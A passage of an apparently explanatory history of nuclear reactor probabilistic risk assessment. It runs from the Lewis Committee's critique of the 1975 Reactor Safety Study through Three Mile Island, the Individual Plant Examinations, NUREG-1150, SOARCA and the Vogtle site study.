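- Estimate: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

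This method, the "square-root bounding model," assumes that the true value has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the two models lie equally far from the middle of that curve. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe either assumption. The lower model was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the upper one was too high by the same factor. They wrote that the procedure's arbitrariness "boggles the mind". Using an ordinary average instead raises the answer several hundredfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the committee rounded to 10⁻⁶.

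A geometric mean also gives an implausible lower bound as much influence as a plausible upper one. If the team had chosen 10⁻¹⁶ as its lower bound, its estimate would have dropped from one in a billion to one in 100 billion, with no new information about control rods. The ordinary average is flawed too, because when the bounds are this far apart, it is always about half the upper bound and the lower one has almost no effect.

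The team had also used the square-root method to conclude that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. The committee found a second mistake in this analysis. The team had calculated the chance that an earthquake would disable one pair of safety systems, but had not allowed for the number of possible pairs, which is 45 for ten systems. The committee cited calculations by Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which earthquakes might contribute significantly, and said that nobody had yet done the work needed to settle the question.

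For the shutdown system as a whole, the committee preferred an estimate based on operating experience. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, inspectors had found that new relays in the shutdown circuit would not open because their plastic coating had not cured properly. NRC staff counted this as one failure of the system in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 per reactor-year. If operators test the system every month, such a fault will go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is

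0.0015 × (2 weeks ÷ 52 weeks) ≈ 0.00006,

or 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the study's figure. At six serious transients a year, a reactor would fail to shut down about once in 3,000 years.

A rate calculated from one event is very uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a twentieth of this estimate to nearly five times the estimate, and it includes the study's figure. The NRC staff had some evidence that Kahl was not a fluke, since tests at the Monticello plant in the United States had revealed a similar problem before the reactor started up. The new estimate's advantage is that readers can see where it came from and how little evidence supports it. Where data were this scarce, the committee advised analysts to give realistic upper and lower bounds instead of a single number and to carry the uncertainty through to the final result, which the team had not done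 for the control rods.

### The Browns Ferry fire

The committee found a similar problem in the team's analysis of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. The fire had disabled many supposedly independent safety systems, and the committee considered it the most serious accident yet at an American commercial reactor of this general type. Seven of the eleven relief valves failed early, and when the other four failed after five and a half hours, the operators could no longer keep the reactor at low pressure. The only pump that could still supply water was one meant for the control rods. It was too small to cool the core for long, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

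The team had estimated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core. This required the probability that the last four valves would fail sooner, when the core was hotter and boiling away water faster. The team assumed that the valves failed at random, with an average life equal to the five and a half hours they had actually lasted. Under the formula for random failures, the probability that they would fail within five and a half hours is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent.

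But the valves had not failed at random. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which the operators had emptied by using the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the team's reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

The committee declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low, or whether the fire had been a near miss. It argued that a meteorite landing 100 yards away is a near miss because it could have landed anywhere, while a car passing five feet away on a two-way street is not, because its driver is steering. To call Browns Ferry a near miss, one would have to identify which parts of the accident were a matter of chance, and the committee thought there were few.

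The committee was more interested in what the fire showed about the inputs to a risk assessment. The builders had broken the rules by running cables for redundant systems too close together, so a fault tree drawn from the plans would have overstated the plant's protection. The fire had started through human error, and people had to improvise to save the reactor. The committee also rejected the team's conclusion that fires contributed little to the overall risk because it found the evidence unconvincing.

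### Medians, means and 98 other reactors

Critics had also objected that the study reported medians instead of means. In a log-normal distribution the mean is higher than the median, because a few very large values raise it. Some readers had mistaken the medians for means and so thought the team was predicting fewer failures than it was. The committee regarded this as a problem of labelling, since anyone who knows the median and the spread can work out the mean.

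That is correct, but the difference matters if the error bands are too narrow. If 90 per cent of a log-normal distribution lies within a factor of five of the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median. For the three control rods, where the bounds are a factor of 1,000 either way, the mean is about 7 in a million, which is higher than the team's upper bound. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean. So if the distributions were log-normal and the error bands were as badly understated as the committee believed, the expected number of accidents would be higher than the study's error bands implied, even if all its medians were right.

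Extending the results from two reactors to 100 added further uncertainty, which the team had not estimated. The two plants were safer than many of those they represented, at least when a reactor failed to shut down. Peach Bottom had a device that automatically stopped its recirculation pumps after such a failure, which cut the calculated probability of a core melt by a factor of ten. Many reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. Surry belonged to a class of pressurised water reactors with substantial protection against this kind of accident.

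### Where the committee sided with the study

Several common criticisms did not persuade the committee, including the claim that many of the probabilities were only somebody's opinion. Lewis and colleagues replied that experienced people can be good judges of probability, as betting odds at racetracks show over the long run. Engineers had estimated the probabilities of individual steps leading to a core melt, often steps of a kind they knew well, rather than simply guessing how likely the melt itself was. The committee asked only that analysts label such judgements clearly and take extra care where nobody has any experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

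The committee also defended using failure rates from other industries, which was better than relying on the few available from reactors. Some of the log-normal curves fitted the data poorly, with every point on one side, but the committee thought the resulting errors were no more than a factor of two or three. It agreed with the decision to leave out sabotage.

The committee found the team's assumption about the lethal dose of radiation as reasonable as any other, though the range of expert opinion could double or halve the number of early deaths. The cancer estimates were more uncertain. The team had assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to those that would occur anyway. If it instead multiplies the existing cancer rate for the rest of a person's life, it would cause about four times as many cancers. The committee thought an upper limit of about five times the team's estimates,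 and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among experts. Nearly all the deaths the team had predicted were from cancer, so this uncertainty affects almost the whole total.

### Accidents missing from the trees

The committee could not agree on whether accidents missing from the study might at least double the overall risk. In the three years since publication, nobody had identified a new accident sequence that important. Operating experience also gave some reassurance. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, which put an upper limit on how often melts occur, and the study's estimate was less than 100 times below that limit. If the trees had omitted an important kind of accident, its early stages might already have occurred, but nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that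 the missing accidents would multiply the risk by a small number at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

In a separate footnote, von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that core melts, from known and unknown causes together, were much rarer than experience had already shown. If he was right, a PRA could still help engineers find weak points, but it could offer the public little reassurance beyond the operating record, which was then about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors.

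### An unreadable study and its reviewers

The committee could not follow many of the calculations, which made them hard to check. The study was nearly a foot thick, and material on a single subject was scattered across the main report and several appendices. About 30 pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, word for word, and a different appendix referred readers to both copies without mentioning that they were identical.

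This had also hampered earlier reviewers, who had little time between the draft of April 1974 and the final version of October 1975. Many of the people best qualified to check the work had jobs in the reactor industry, which might have inhibited them. When reviewers found mistakes, the team often failed to correct them. One company told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version. The team also ignored repeated requests to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as early deaths. In reply to a comment about groundwater, the team had written that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted level. The committee redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level.

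The committee also blamed the critics, many of whom had sent in comments without analysis or technical knowledge to support them. Some NRC staff had responded to the criticism with what the committee called a "siege mentality" and kept defending the control-rod calculation long after they should have given it up.

Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, made the more serious charge that the team had dishonestly suppressed a section on quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that builders follow the design. Gilbert, a team member, had written in memos that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that government inspectors had found. He recommended the second approach, but the final study left out the section.

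The committee found the charge of dishonesty without merit, though it said the team deserved strong disapproval for even considering the first approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the review. The explanations for the omission differed. The team said the section was not relevant to the task for which it had been written, while Gilbert told the committee that leaving it out was right because opponents could have misused the facts. His account suggests that concern about public reaction influenced what readers got to see, though it does not prove that anyone acted dishonestly.

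### The NRC's statement of January 1979

Before responding, the NRC asked its staff how much they had relied on the study. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer who shared the chairman's surname, later sent their answer to the appeal board for a plant in Kansas. The staff had often mentioned the study but seldom relied on it substantively in licensing. They found only three uses that needed reconsideration, which concerned the requirements for a proposed breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, a safety target for failures to shut down, and the reliability of direct-current power supplies. The staff also admitted that most NRC letters citing the study's results had not properly explained the uncertainty. Withdrawing support for the overall risk estimate would therefore affect few licensing decisions, but it would embarrass the NRC, which had called the study "soundly based and impressive"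 in 1975.

The commissioners accepted the committee's findings in a statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress on 18 January. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They also said that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically in regulation or public policy, and that the NRC "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident.

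The commissioners did not withdraw the study or reject its method. They expected the staff to keep using parts of it where the data and techniques were good enough, and they supported wider use of PRA in regulatory decisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later wrote in *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) that the commission "did not endorse" the summary, which understates the retreat.

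Both sides of the nuclear debate found support in the statement. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report five days later, Henry Kendall, a physicist and founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the NRC had repudiated the study's central findings, and called for a review of every operating reactor. John Taylor, who ran the reactor business at Westinghouse, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and planned to use the techniques more effectively. Harold Lewis did not think his committee's work justified re-examining every reactor. He said that nuclear power was no less safe than people had thought, although they knew less about its safety than they had believed.

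The instructions that the commissioners gave their staff were more specific than the statement:

- Anyone sending out the study had to include the committee's report and the new statement.
- Staff could use PRA to compare accidents or designs, but the study's probabilities could not be the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They could not use its model of deaths and contamination as the basis for licensing a particular site until somebody had improved and tested it.
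- When comparing reactors with other risks, they had to show how uncertain the estimates were and point out how hard it is to have high confidence in figures far below those set by experience.

The last of these closely followed von Hippel's footnote. The commissioners gave the staff until 30 June 1979 to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment.

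## Three Mile Island and the study of individual plants

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement on the Reactor Safety Study, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident made PRA respectable again and led analysts to study plants individually. The 1975 study had used two plants to represent 100, but in the two decades after the accident, nearly every American reactor got a study of its own.

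### The accident of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. One loop of water carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where water in a second loop boiled to drive the turbine. At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the steam generators were running out of water to remove it. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Bartel traces the closed valves to an unauthorised maintenance procedure.

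Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor loop rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only which signal the controls had sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

The plant now had a small loss-of-coolant accident that nobody in the control room knew about. Emergency pumps came on automatically and began replacing the lost water. But as the pressure dropped, steam formed in the reactor loop and pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the loop's pressure. The operators judged how full the loop was by the water level in this tank, which was high, so they cut back the emergency flow. They also discounted alarms about the temperature in the containment. After more than an hour, steam in the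 water made the main pumps circulating it through the core vibrate, and the operators shut them off. The upper part of the core boiled dry and the fuel began to melt. The leak continued for more than two hours before anyone closed a second valve to stop it.

The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and people nearby received no significant dose of radiation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the operators' actions had worsened "what should have been a minor incident". It also found that their training was deficient and that the equipment failures had helped hide the plant's true condition from them.

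### Had the 1975 study predicted it?

Wellock writes that the Reactor Safety Study had "prophetically" identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and that this restored the study's credibility. His description is fair about the kind of accident, since the study had stressed small leaks and human error. The Lewis Committee had wanted the NRC to pay more attention to both. *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, a separate statement by a member of the President's Commission, also called for more analysis and planning for small breaks, although it found no basis in the inquiry's facts for calling reactors unsafe.

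The study did not include the accident. The pressurised water reactor it had modelled, Surry, was a Westinghouse design with a different type of steam generator, so the accident sequences at the two plants are not directly comparable. More importantly, according to Bartel, the Surry analysis had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. It did include an omitted step, failing to reset the emergency cooling, but the operators at Three Mile Island deliberately took a harmful step because they had misunderstood what was happening. Analysts call this an error of commission, and it is hard to put in a fault tree because a confused person might do so many wrong things. In 1997 the NRC was still working on ways to include such errors in PRAs, according to *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* (Callan, 1997), a progress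 report from the agency's executive director for operations.

The study was more accurate about consequences. It had estimated that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and the accident at Three Mile Island was consistent with that. But the accident was a fairly weak test of the estimate, because the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and never reached the containment.

The accident is weaker evidence about the study's frequency of core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the total was 500, the study's figure implies a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one core melt. At the top of the study's range, 3 in 10,000, the chance would be about 14 per cent. A single accident can't establish the true frequency, but it was more likely to happen if that frequency was near the top of the range or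 above it. That would fit the Lewis Committee's view that the error bands were too narrow.

### The inquiries, and the studies of Zion and Indian Point

Two official inquiries recommended more use of PRA, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Kemeny Commission endorsed wider use of PRA in safety analysis. The NRC's Special Inquiry Group, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, went further in 1980 and urged the agency to rely increasingly on quantitative risk assessment. Both groups saw PRA as the best available guide to which accidents mattered and how to prevent them. Neither asked for a better estimate of total risk to show the public, which the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted in 1972.

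Reactor owners soon began paying for their own studies. The most ambitious early ones covered Zion, north of Chicago (1981), and Indian Point, north of New York City (1982). So many people lived near these sites that the NRC was considering whether the plants needed extra protection. The studies extended to Level 3, which covers harm to people and land, and included fires and earthquakes in the main analysis. The 1975 team had dismissed both hazards, but they turned out to be important contributors to risk.

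The Indian Point study became evidence in a dispute over whether the plant should stay open. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC in 1979 to shut it down, and in response the agency held special hearings in 1982 and 1983 on how much risk the two reactors posed and how they compared with others. The owners relied on their PRA, and the NRC paid for an outside review of it. GAO also wrote a report on the study in 1983 at the request of a House subcommittee. In 1985 the commissioners allowed both reactors to keep running. The owners had used their PRA much as the Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to use the Reactor Safety Study, to show that a reactor was safe enough, but this time opponents could challenge the analysis in a formal proceeding.

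Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, recalled that these studies set a new direction but that regulators did not follow at first, perhaps because they thought the work would burden owners too much. He had worked on the Zion and Indian Point studies, so he is not a neutral judge of their importance, but the studies did burden owners. According to GAO, a full study could cost several million dollars and take two years. The NRC's reviews of four large studies cost $200,000 to $600,000 each and took from 9 to more than 18 months, partly because the NRC had few experts and no standard procedures.

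At least 18 more PRAs followed the original two between 1975 and 1983. Some found faults that owners could repair at once. One owner discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, reported the problem to the NRC and quickly fixed it. The studies also showed how poorly the original two plants represented the rest. *Task IIC Reliability Engineering and Risk Assessment*, the NRC's account of a programme of plant studies begun after the accident, noted that about a third of published PRAs had predicted core melts more often than once in 10,000 years, at least twice the Reactor Safety Study's average rate.

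### The Individual Plant Examinations

From 1981 the industry ran its own research programme on severe accidents, aiming to avoid new NRC rules. It argued that these accidents were extremely unlikely and would release less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. The NRC did not conclude that new rules were needed, and in August 1985 its commissioners declared that existing plants posed no undue risk and that they saw no basis for immediate action. But individual PRAs kept revealing weaknesses that were peculiar to one plant and cheap to fix. The NRC therefore sent every owner *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (November 1988), better known as Generic Letter 88-20, asking them to look for such weaknesses and report what they found.

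The request covered accidents that begin inside the plant, including internal floods, while the reactor is at full power. The NRC received 75 reports on 108 reactors. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, a draft review from November 1996, lists the contents of a typical report: the plant's CDF, the initiating events and their frequencies, the failure probabilities for equipment and operators, the leading accident sequences, an analysis of the containment, and any vulnerabilities and improvements.

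Plant owners submitted reports about their PRAs but kept the working models, each with thousands of linked failures, and the NRC drew its conclusions solely from the reported results. A reviewer could see that an owner had put the chance of some operator error at 1 in 1,000, but could not change it to 1 in 100 and rerun the model to see the effect on the core damage frequency. The Union of Concerned Scientists later complained that the NRC had also set no minimum standards for the calculations.

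NRC staff had been using the reports to brief inspectors on what to look for at each plant. By 1997, according to Callan, many of the reports were so out of date that the staff stopped these briefings and told inspectors to consult the owners' current PRAs where they could get them.

### What counted as a vulnerability

The NRC never defined "vulnerability", so each owner chose its own test. Some used the agency's targets of 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release. Others ranked components by how much they affected the result. For about a third of the plants, the reviewers could find no specific definition at all. About a fifth of plants used some version of guidelines from an industry body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council. These sorted accident sequences into groups and suggested a response to each group according to its frequency or, for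 the more serious groups, its share of the plant's total:

| Core damage from one group of sequences (per year) | Or share of total CDF | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 50% | Find a cost-effective change to the plant or its procedures, preferably one that removes the cause |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20% to 50% | Improve emergency procedures or make minor changes to equipment |
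| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | – | Have guidance ready for managing the accident |
| Less than 1 in a million | – | None |

The two tests can give different results. If a plant has a CDF of 1 in 100,000 and one group of sequences makes up 60 per cent of it, that group belongs in the top row by its share but in the third row by its frequency, 6 in a million. Several owners dropped the test of shares, arguing that a large part of a small number was not worth worrying about. Their argument relies on the CDF being accurate, but a PRA's absolute figures are less reliable than its comparisons, so these owners had dropped the stronger test.

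Few owners reported anything they called a vulnerability, but nearly all found equipment or procedures that might be worth improving, and one added diesel generators. In its draft review, the NRC judged that the resulting changes had made the industry safer and might not have happened without the programme. Some owners had already counted improvements when they calculated their core damage frequencies, and in 1997 the agency was still planning how to check that they had made those improvements.

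### Fires, earthquakes and floods

A companion programme dealt with external events. The NRC's *Generic Letter No. 88-20, Supplement 4*, issued in June 1991, extended the search to earthquakes, high winds, external floods and accidents at nearby facilities. It also covered fires inside the plant, which analysts often group with external events because one fire can disable many systems at once.

Owners did not have to do a PRA for these hazards. Of the first 24 reports the staff reviewed, 13 used a PRA for earthquakes and one combined a PRA with another method. Eight used a margin assessment, in which engineers choose a strong earthquake and check whether the plant could withstand it, without estimating how often core damage would occur. The other two used methods specific to their sites. Even the reports that estimated a CDF relied on so many simplifications that Callan thought comparing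 CDFs between plants was not particularly meaningful.

The inspections were often more useful than the calculations. Engineers walked through every plant looking for things an earthquake might shake loose, and owners then anchored equipment, bolted cabinets together, installed missing bolts and replaced vulnerable relays. One report described repairs to a flood wall and the strengthening of two neighbouring fossil-fuel units' chimneys, which a high wind might have brought down. None of the 24 owners declared a fire vulnerability, but about half reported making some improvement to fire safety.

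The staff found weaknesses in the analyses. Few owners had modelled in detail what operators would do during a fire, and some had used optimistic data. Those who considered the failure of an upstream dam used general failure rates, ignoring the dam's type and age. Even so, the staff concluded that earthquakes or fires could in some cases contribute nearly as much to core damage as all the internal causes.

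### Why similar plants got different numbers

The CDFs for internal events ranged from below 1 in a million per year to above 1 in 10,000 per year. Camp, Dingman and colleagues examined the reasons for this range in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. Boiling water reactors had lower CDFs on average because they have more ways to get water into the core and can more easily reduce the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to work. Among pressurised water reactors, Babcock & Wilcox plants, the kind that had melted at Three Mile Island, generally had the lowest CDFs, and Westinghouse plants with three cooling loops had the highest. But the difference between these two groups' averages was only about as large as the spread within either group.

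Much of the spread came from real differences in equipment. The systems that supply electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air vary a great deal from plant to plant, and a failure in one of them can disable several safety systems. A plant with more diesel generators or longer-lasting batteries will do better in a power cut. In some pressurised water reactors, the emergency cooling switches automatically to a second source of water after a leak, while in others the operators have to switch it manually. Among plants whose owners found this manual step important and reported its contribution, it accounted for about 6 per cent of the CDF on average and 16 per cent at most.

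Other differences came from the analysts' assumptions. Some assumed that steam from a failed containment would disable the pumps supplying the core, and others that the pumps would keep running. Only some counted on unusual sources of water, such as the fire hoses' supply.

Differences in hardware are sometimes hard to separate from differences in assumptions. The main pumps in a pressurised water reactor have seals around their shafts, and if the seals lose their cooling they may leak, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident. Most Babcock & Wilcox plants use a different seal design from Westinghouse plants, which helps to explain their lower core damage frequencies (CDFs). The seals are a difference in hardware, but their effect on the CDF depended on the industry's belief that the Babcock & Wilcox seals were less likely to fail.

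Human error was the hardest risk to estimate. If the high-pressure pumps fail in a boiling water reactor, the operators have to lower the pressure so that the low-pressure pumps can take over. An automatic system could do this, but emergency procedures at most plants tell operators to block it, so the core's safety depends on their remembering to lower the pressure by hand. About 80 per cent of the studies of boiling water reactors found this action important. Even without the highest and lowest values, their estimates of the chance that operators would fail differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100.

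Suppose that a hypothetical plant needs this action twice in 1,000 years, and that core damage follows if the operators fail. If their chance of failure is 1 in 10, the sequence has a frequency of 2 in 10,000 per year, which puts it in the top row of the industry's table. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the frequency for the same plant drops to 2 in a million per year, and the owner need only have guidance ready.

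Camp and colleagues found reasonable explanations for much of the variation. One low figure for the Cooper plant applied to a slow accident in which operators would have up to four hours to act. Camp and colleagues could not readily explain why the figures for Fermi and Limerick were generally lower than those for Nine Mile Point and Dresden. The lowest value of all, at Susquehanna, resulted directly from its analysts' method.

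They also warned that similar results from different plants proved little. An owner that assumed its operators were average might get about the same figure as other owners and still be wrong, and many owners had not analysed human error well. To find out how much of the spread in CDFs reflected real differences between plants, the NRC would have had to rerun the plants' models under common assumptions, but the owners held the models.

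## How estimates of American reactor risk were revised, from NUREG-1150 to the present

The NRC paid for its own series of national studies alongside the plant owners' examinations. Over four decades, the estimated harm from an accident has mostly fallen, while the estimated frequency of core damage has both risen and fallen, partly because later analysts counted more kinds of accident.

In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, finished the first of these studies after Three Mile Island. The work, done for the NRC, dealt with how far reactors should be from cities. Sandia's analysts used a computer program, CRAC-II, to calculate the harm that each of a set of standard radioactive releases would do at 91 sites in different weather. They assumed the releases and did not estimate how often a given plant would produce one. The study became famous for its estimates of consequences,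 which were quoted without probabilities.

A congressional subcommittee published the worst results that November, including about 100,000 early deaths around the Salem plant in New Jersey. Opponents of nuclear power quoted such figures for decades. The Salem figure was for the largest release, whose probability the NRC put at roughly 1 in 100,000 per year, in the worst weather the program had tried, with the wind blowing towards a large population.

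### NUREG-1150 and its first draft

The next full risk assessment was the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* of December 1990, usually called NUREG-1150. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, the agency's executive director, Taylor (1990), sent the commissioners two outside reviews of the study. One came from a committee led by Herbert Kouts, who had also sat on the Lewis Committee. The Kouts committee traced the project to Three Mile Island, where far less radioactive material escaped than the Reactor Safety Study would have led people to expect. The NRC first reassessed source terms and then decided to recalculate the whole risk for several plants.

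NUREG-1150 reexamined Surry and Peach Bottom and added Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It described each plant as it stood in March 1988, running at full power. It analyzed fires and earthquakes only for Surry and Peach Bottom. For Zion, it updated the owner's 1981 PRA instead of starting a new one.

The first draft of NUREG-1150, dated February 1987, drew 55 sets of comments totalling about 800 pages and reviews by three committees. The reviewers found defects in the method, and particularly objected that the team had consulted too narrow a group of experts and recorded too little of their reasoning. The NRC had the work redone with better data and a new procedure for questioning experts. A committee of the American Nuclear Society called the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed that nobody should use its results any more.

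### Questioning the experts

Many inputs concerned events nobody had observed, such as how much hydrogen a melting core would produce. For the second draft, the NRC set up seven panels of 3 to 10 people from industry, universities, the agency and its contractors. Decision analysts trained the members to estimate probabilities. The members practised on almanac questions with known answers, because feedback can reduce overconfidence.

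Each panel heard several days of evidence and then had one to four months to work. The members met again to explain their methods, but gave their probabilities in private so that the group would not sway them. An analyst turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution, which the expert then checked. The team averaged the distributions, giving every expert equal weight.

One question was how often check valves of the kind that had worried the 1975 team at Surry would fail. Another was whether molten debris would burn through the steel shell of Peach Bottom's containment, and the experts disagreed sharply about this. If half a panel thinks an event is nearly certain and half thinks it is nearly impossible, the average is about 50 per cent, which no member believes. But the average at least shows that the question is open, and a reader can look up the reasons on each side, which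 was impossible with the 1975 team's square-root method.

The analysts sampled from the distributions using a method called Latin hypercube sampling. To produce 200 samples, the computer divides each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each. It then combines the values into 200 complete sets of inputs, and the analysts run each set through the calculation, from the first equipment failure to the release. The spread of the 200 results is the uncertainty in the estimate. This partly met one of the Lewis Committee's main complaints, but although the analysts varied the weather, they did not treat the model of doses and health effects as uncertain in the same way. They also warned that a mean could shift by a factor of two by chance in the sampling.

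### Results for five plants

The NRC reported each plant's CDF as a distribution. For accidents starting inside the plant, the results were as follows:

| Plant | Reactor type | Mean core damage frequency (per million reactor-years) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | Pressurised water | 40 | 7 to 130 |
| Sequoyah | Pressurised water | 57 | 12 to 180 |
| Zion | Pressurised water | 340 | 110 to 840 |
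| Peach Bottom | Boiling water | 4.5 | 0.35 to 13 |
| Grand Gulf | Boiling water | 4 | 0.2 to 12 |

Zion's figure was high largely because losing one cooling-water system could cause the seals on the main pumps to leak, and the emergency pumps needed to replace the lost water depended on the same system. The owner, Commonwealth Edison, committed to changes, and the recalculated mean fell to about 60.

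The Reactor Safety Study reported medians in 1975, so medians are the fair basis for comparison. Surry's median fell from 60 to 23 per million reactor-years, and Peach Bottom's from about 30 to 2. On the Kouts committee's advice, the NRC warned readers to be cautious about any CDF below 10 per million, because events missing from the analysis could matter more than those in it. The means for both boiling water reactors are below that level, so Peach Bottom's drop is less impressive than it looks.

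Estimates of earthquake risk could depend heavily on which experts the NRC used. A research programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and another run by the electricity industry had each used expert panels to estimate how often strong earthquakes would strike eastern sites. The NRC considered both programmes sound and reported both sets of results. For Peach Bottom, the Livermore estimates gave a mean of 77 core-damaging earthquakes per million years, while the industry's gave 3. Using the Livermore estimates, earthquakes would damage the core 17 times as often as all internal causes combined.

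The NRC also compared the plants with its safety goals, which limit the risk to people living nearby to a thousandth of their other risks. The estimated risks were well below the goals for internal accidents at all five plants and for fires at the two plants where the team studied them. At Surry, internal accidents would cause an average of 2 early deaths per million years.

The comparison left out earthquakes. The NRC argued that a shock strong enough to wreck a reactor would also destroy houses and perhaps dams, so the reactor's share of the harm would mean little by itself. That is reasonable, but leaving out earthquakes made the results look better. The NRC's *Surry NUREG-1150 Master List of Sequences*, a later tabulation that includes earthquakes at the Livermore frequencies, puts a neighbour's risk of early death at about 2 in 10 million per year. This is below the goal of about 5 in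 10 million, but by less than a factor of three. The margin for cancer is still about sixtyfold.

### What the second review found

The Kouts committee, whose members included Norman Rasmussen and experts from Germany, Sweden and Britain, reviewed the second draft for about a year without repeating the calculations. It recommended publishing the study without major reanalysis, but Taylor's enclosure also lists many reservations.

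The analysts had left out errors of commission, accidents during shutdown and sabotage, as most PRAs did. The results depended heavily on the chance that all of a station's batteries would fail together, and the committee wanted better evidence for that estimate. For a blackout at Surry, the analysts had assumed, without explaining why, that the plant could survive for three hours without working instruments after its batteries ran down, and then recover. They had also given some credit for improvised repairs that no procedure described, and the committee thought the baseline figure should have excluded it.

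### SOARCA

In 2007 the NRC began the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, or SOARCA, to give a realistic account of what a severe accident would do, partly to replace the CRAC-II figures that people were still quoting. The analysts followed a few accidents at Peach Bottom and Surry in detail, rather than trying to list every possible one, and published the results in 2012. A study of Sequoyah and analyses of the uncertainty followed.

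Most of the chosen accidents were blackouts in which a plant loses all its alternating current, typically after an earthquake. The analysts simulated the melting core and the containment with MELCOR, a computer code that drew on decades of experiments. They modelled evacuation using each site's roads and population, and assumed that one person in 200 would refuse to leave. They simulated each accident once with the staff using emergency equipment successfully and once without.

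Even in the runs without it, the releases were generally later and smaller than in earlier studies. In a fast-moving blackout at Surry, the containment held for about a day. When both check valves failed at Surry, the release began roughly half a day into the accident, and only a few per cent of the core's caesium escaped. The 1975 study had assumed that the release would begin after two and a half hours and that half the caesium would escape. Since nearly everyone would have left in time, the analysts expected essentially no early deaths. If one of these accidents happened, a person living within 10 miles would have a chance of fatal cancer of the order of 1 in 10,000, mostly from returning to lightly contaminated land.

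Critics objected that the choice of accidents limits what a study like SOARCA can show. SOARCA generally included only accidents with a frequency of at least 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 10 million if the radioactive material would bypass the containment. But an accident ten times rarer than the cut-off adds as much risk as one at the cut-off if it does ten times the harm. SOARCA also dealt with one reactor at a time and left out spent fuel.

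The NRC answered that it had never meant to calculate total risk, that its thresholds captured the accidents that mattered most, and that research had shown some of the violent containment failures in older studies to be extremely unlikely. The last point is a good reason to leave out those failures. The thresholds are harder to defend, because frequency is a poor guide to harm. For example, the first entry in the NRC's list for Surry, an earthquake after which the core melts through the reactor vessel but the containment holds, accounts for 15 per cent of the total accident frequency but, to one decimal place, 0.0 per cent of the risk of early death. SOARCA is good evidence that the accidents it covered would be slower and less deadly than people had thought, but it can't show that the accidents it left out are unimportant.

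### A whole site, 2011 to 2026

While SOARCA was under way, three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, and the operators feared damage to the spent fuel. In September 2011 the commissioners ordered a Level 3 PRA of an entire site. The owner of Vogtle, in Georgia, volunteered Units 1 and 2, both pressurised water reactors. The analysis covers the reactors both at power and when shut down, two connected spent fuel pools, and the dry casks that hold older fuel.

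According to the NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)*, the drafts appeared between April 2022 and September 2025. They deal in turn with:

- accidents inside the plant (Volume 3)
- fires, earthquakes and high winds (Volume 4)
- shutdown (Volume 5)
- the fuel pools (Volume 6)
- the casks (Volume 7)
- the site as a whole (Volume 8)

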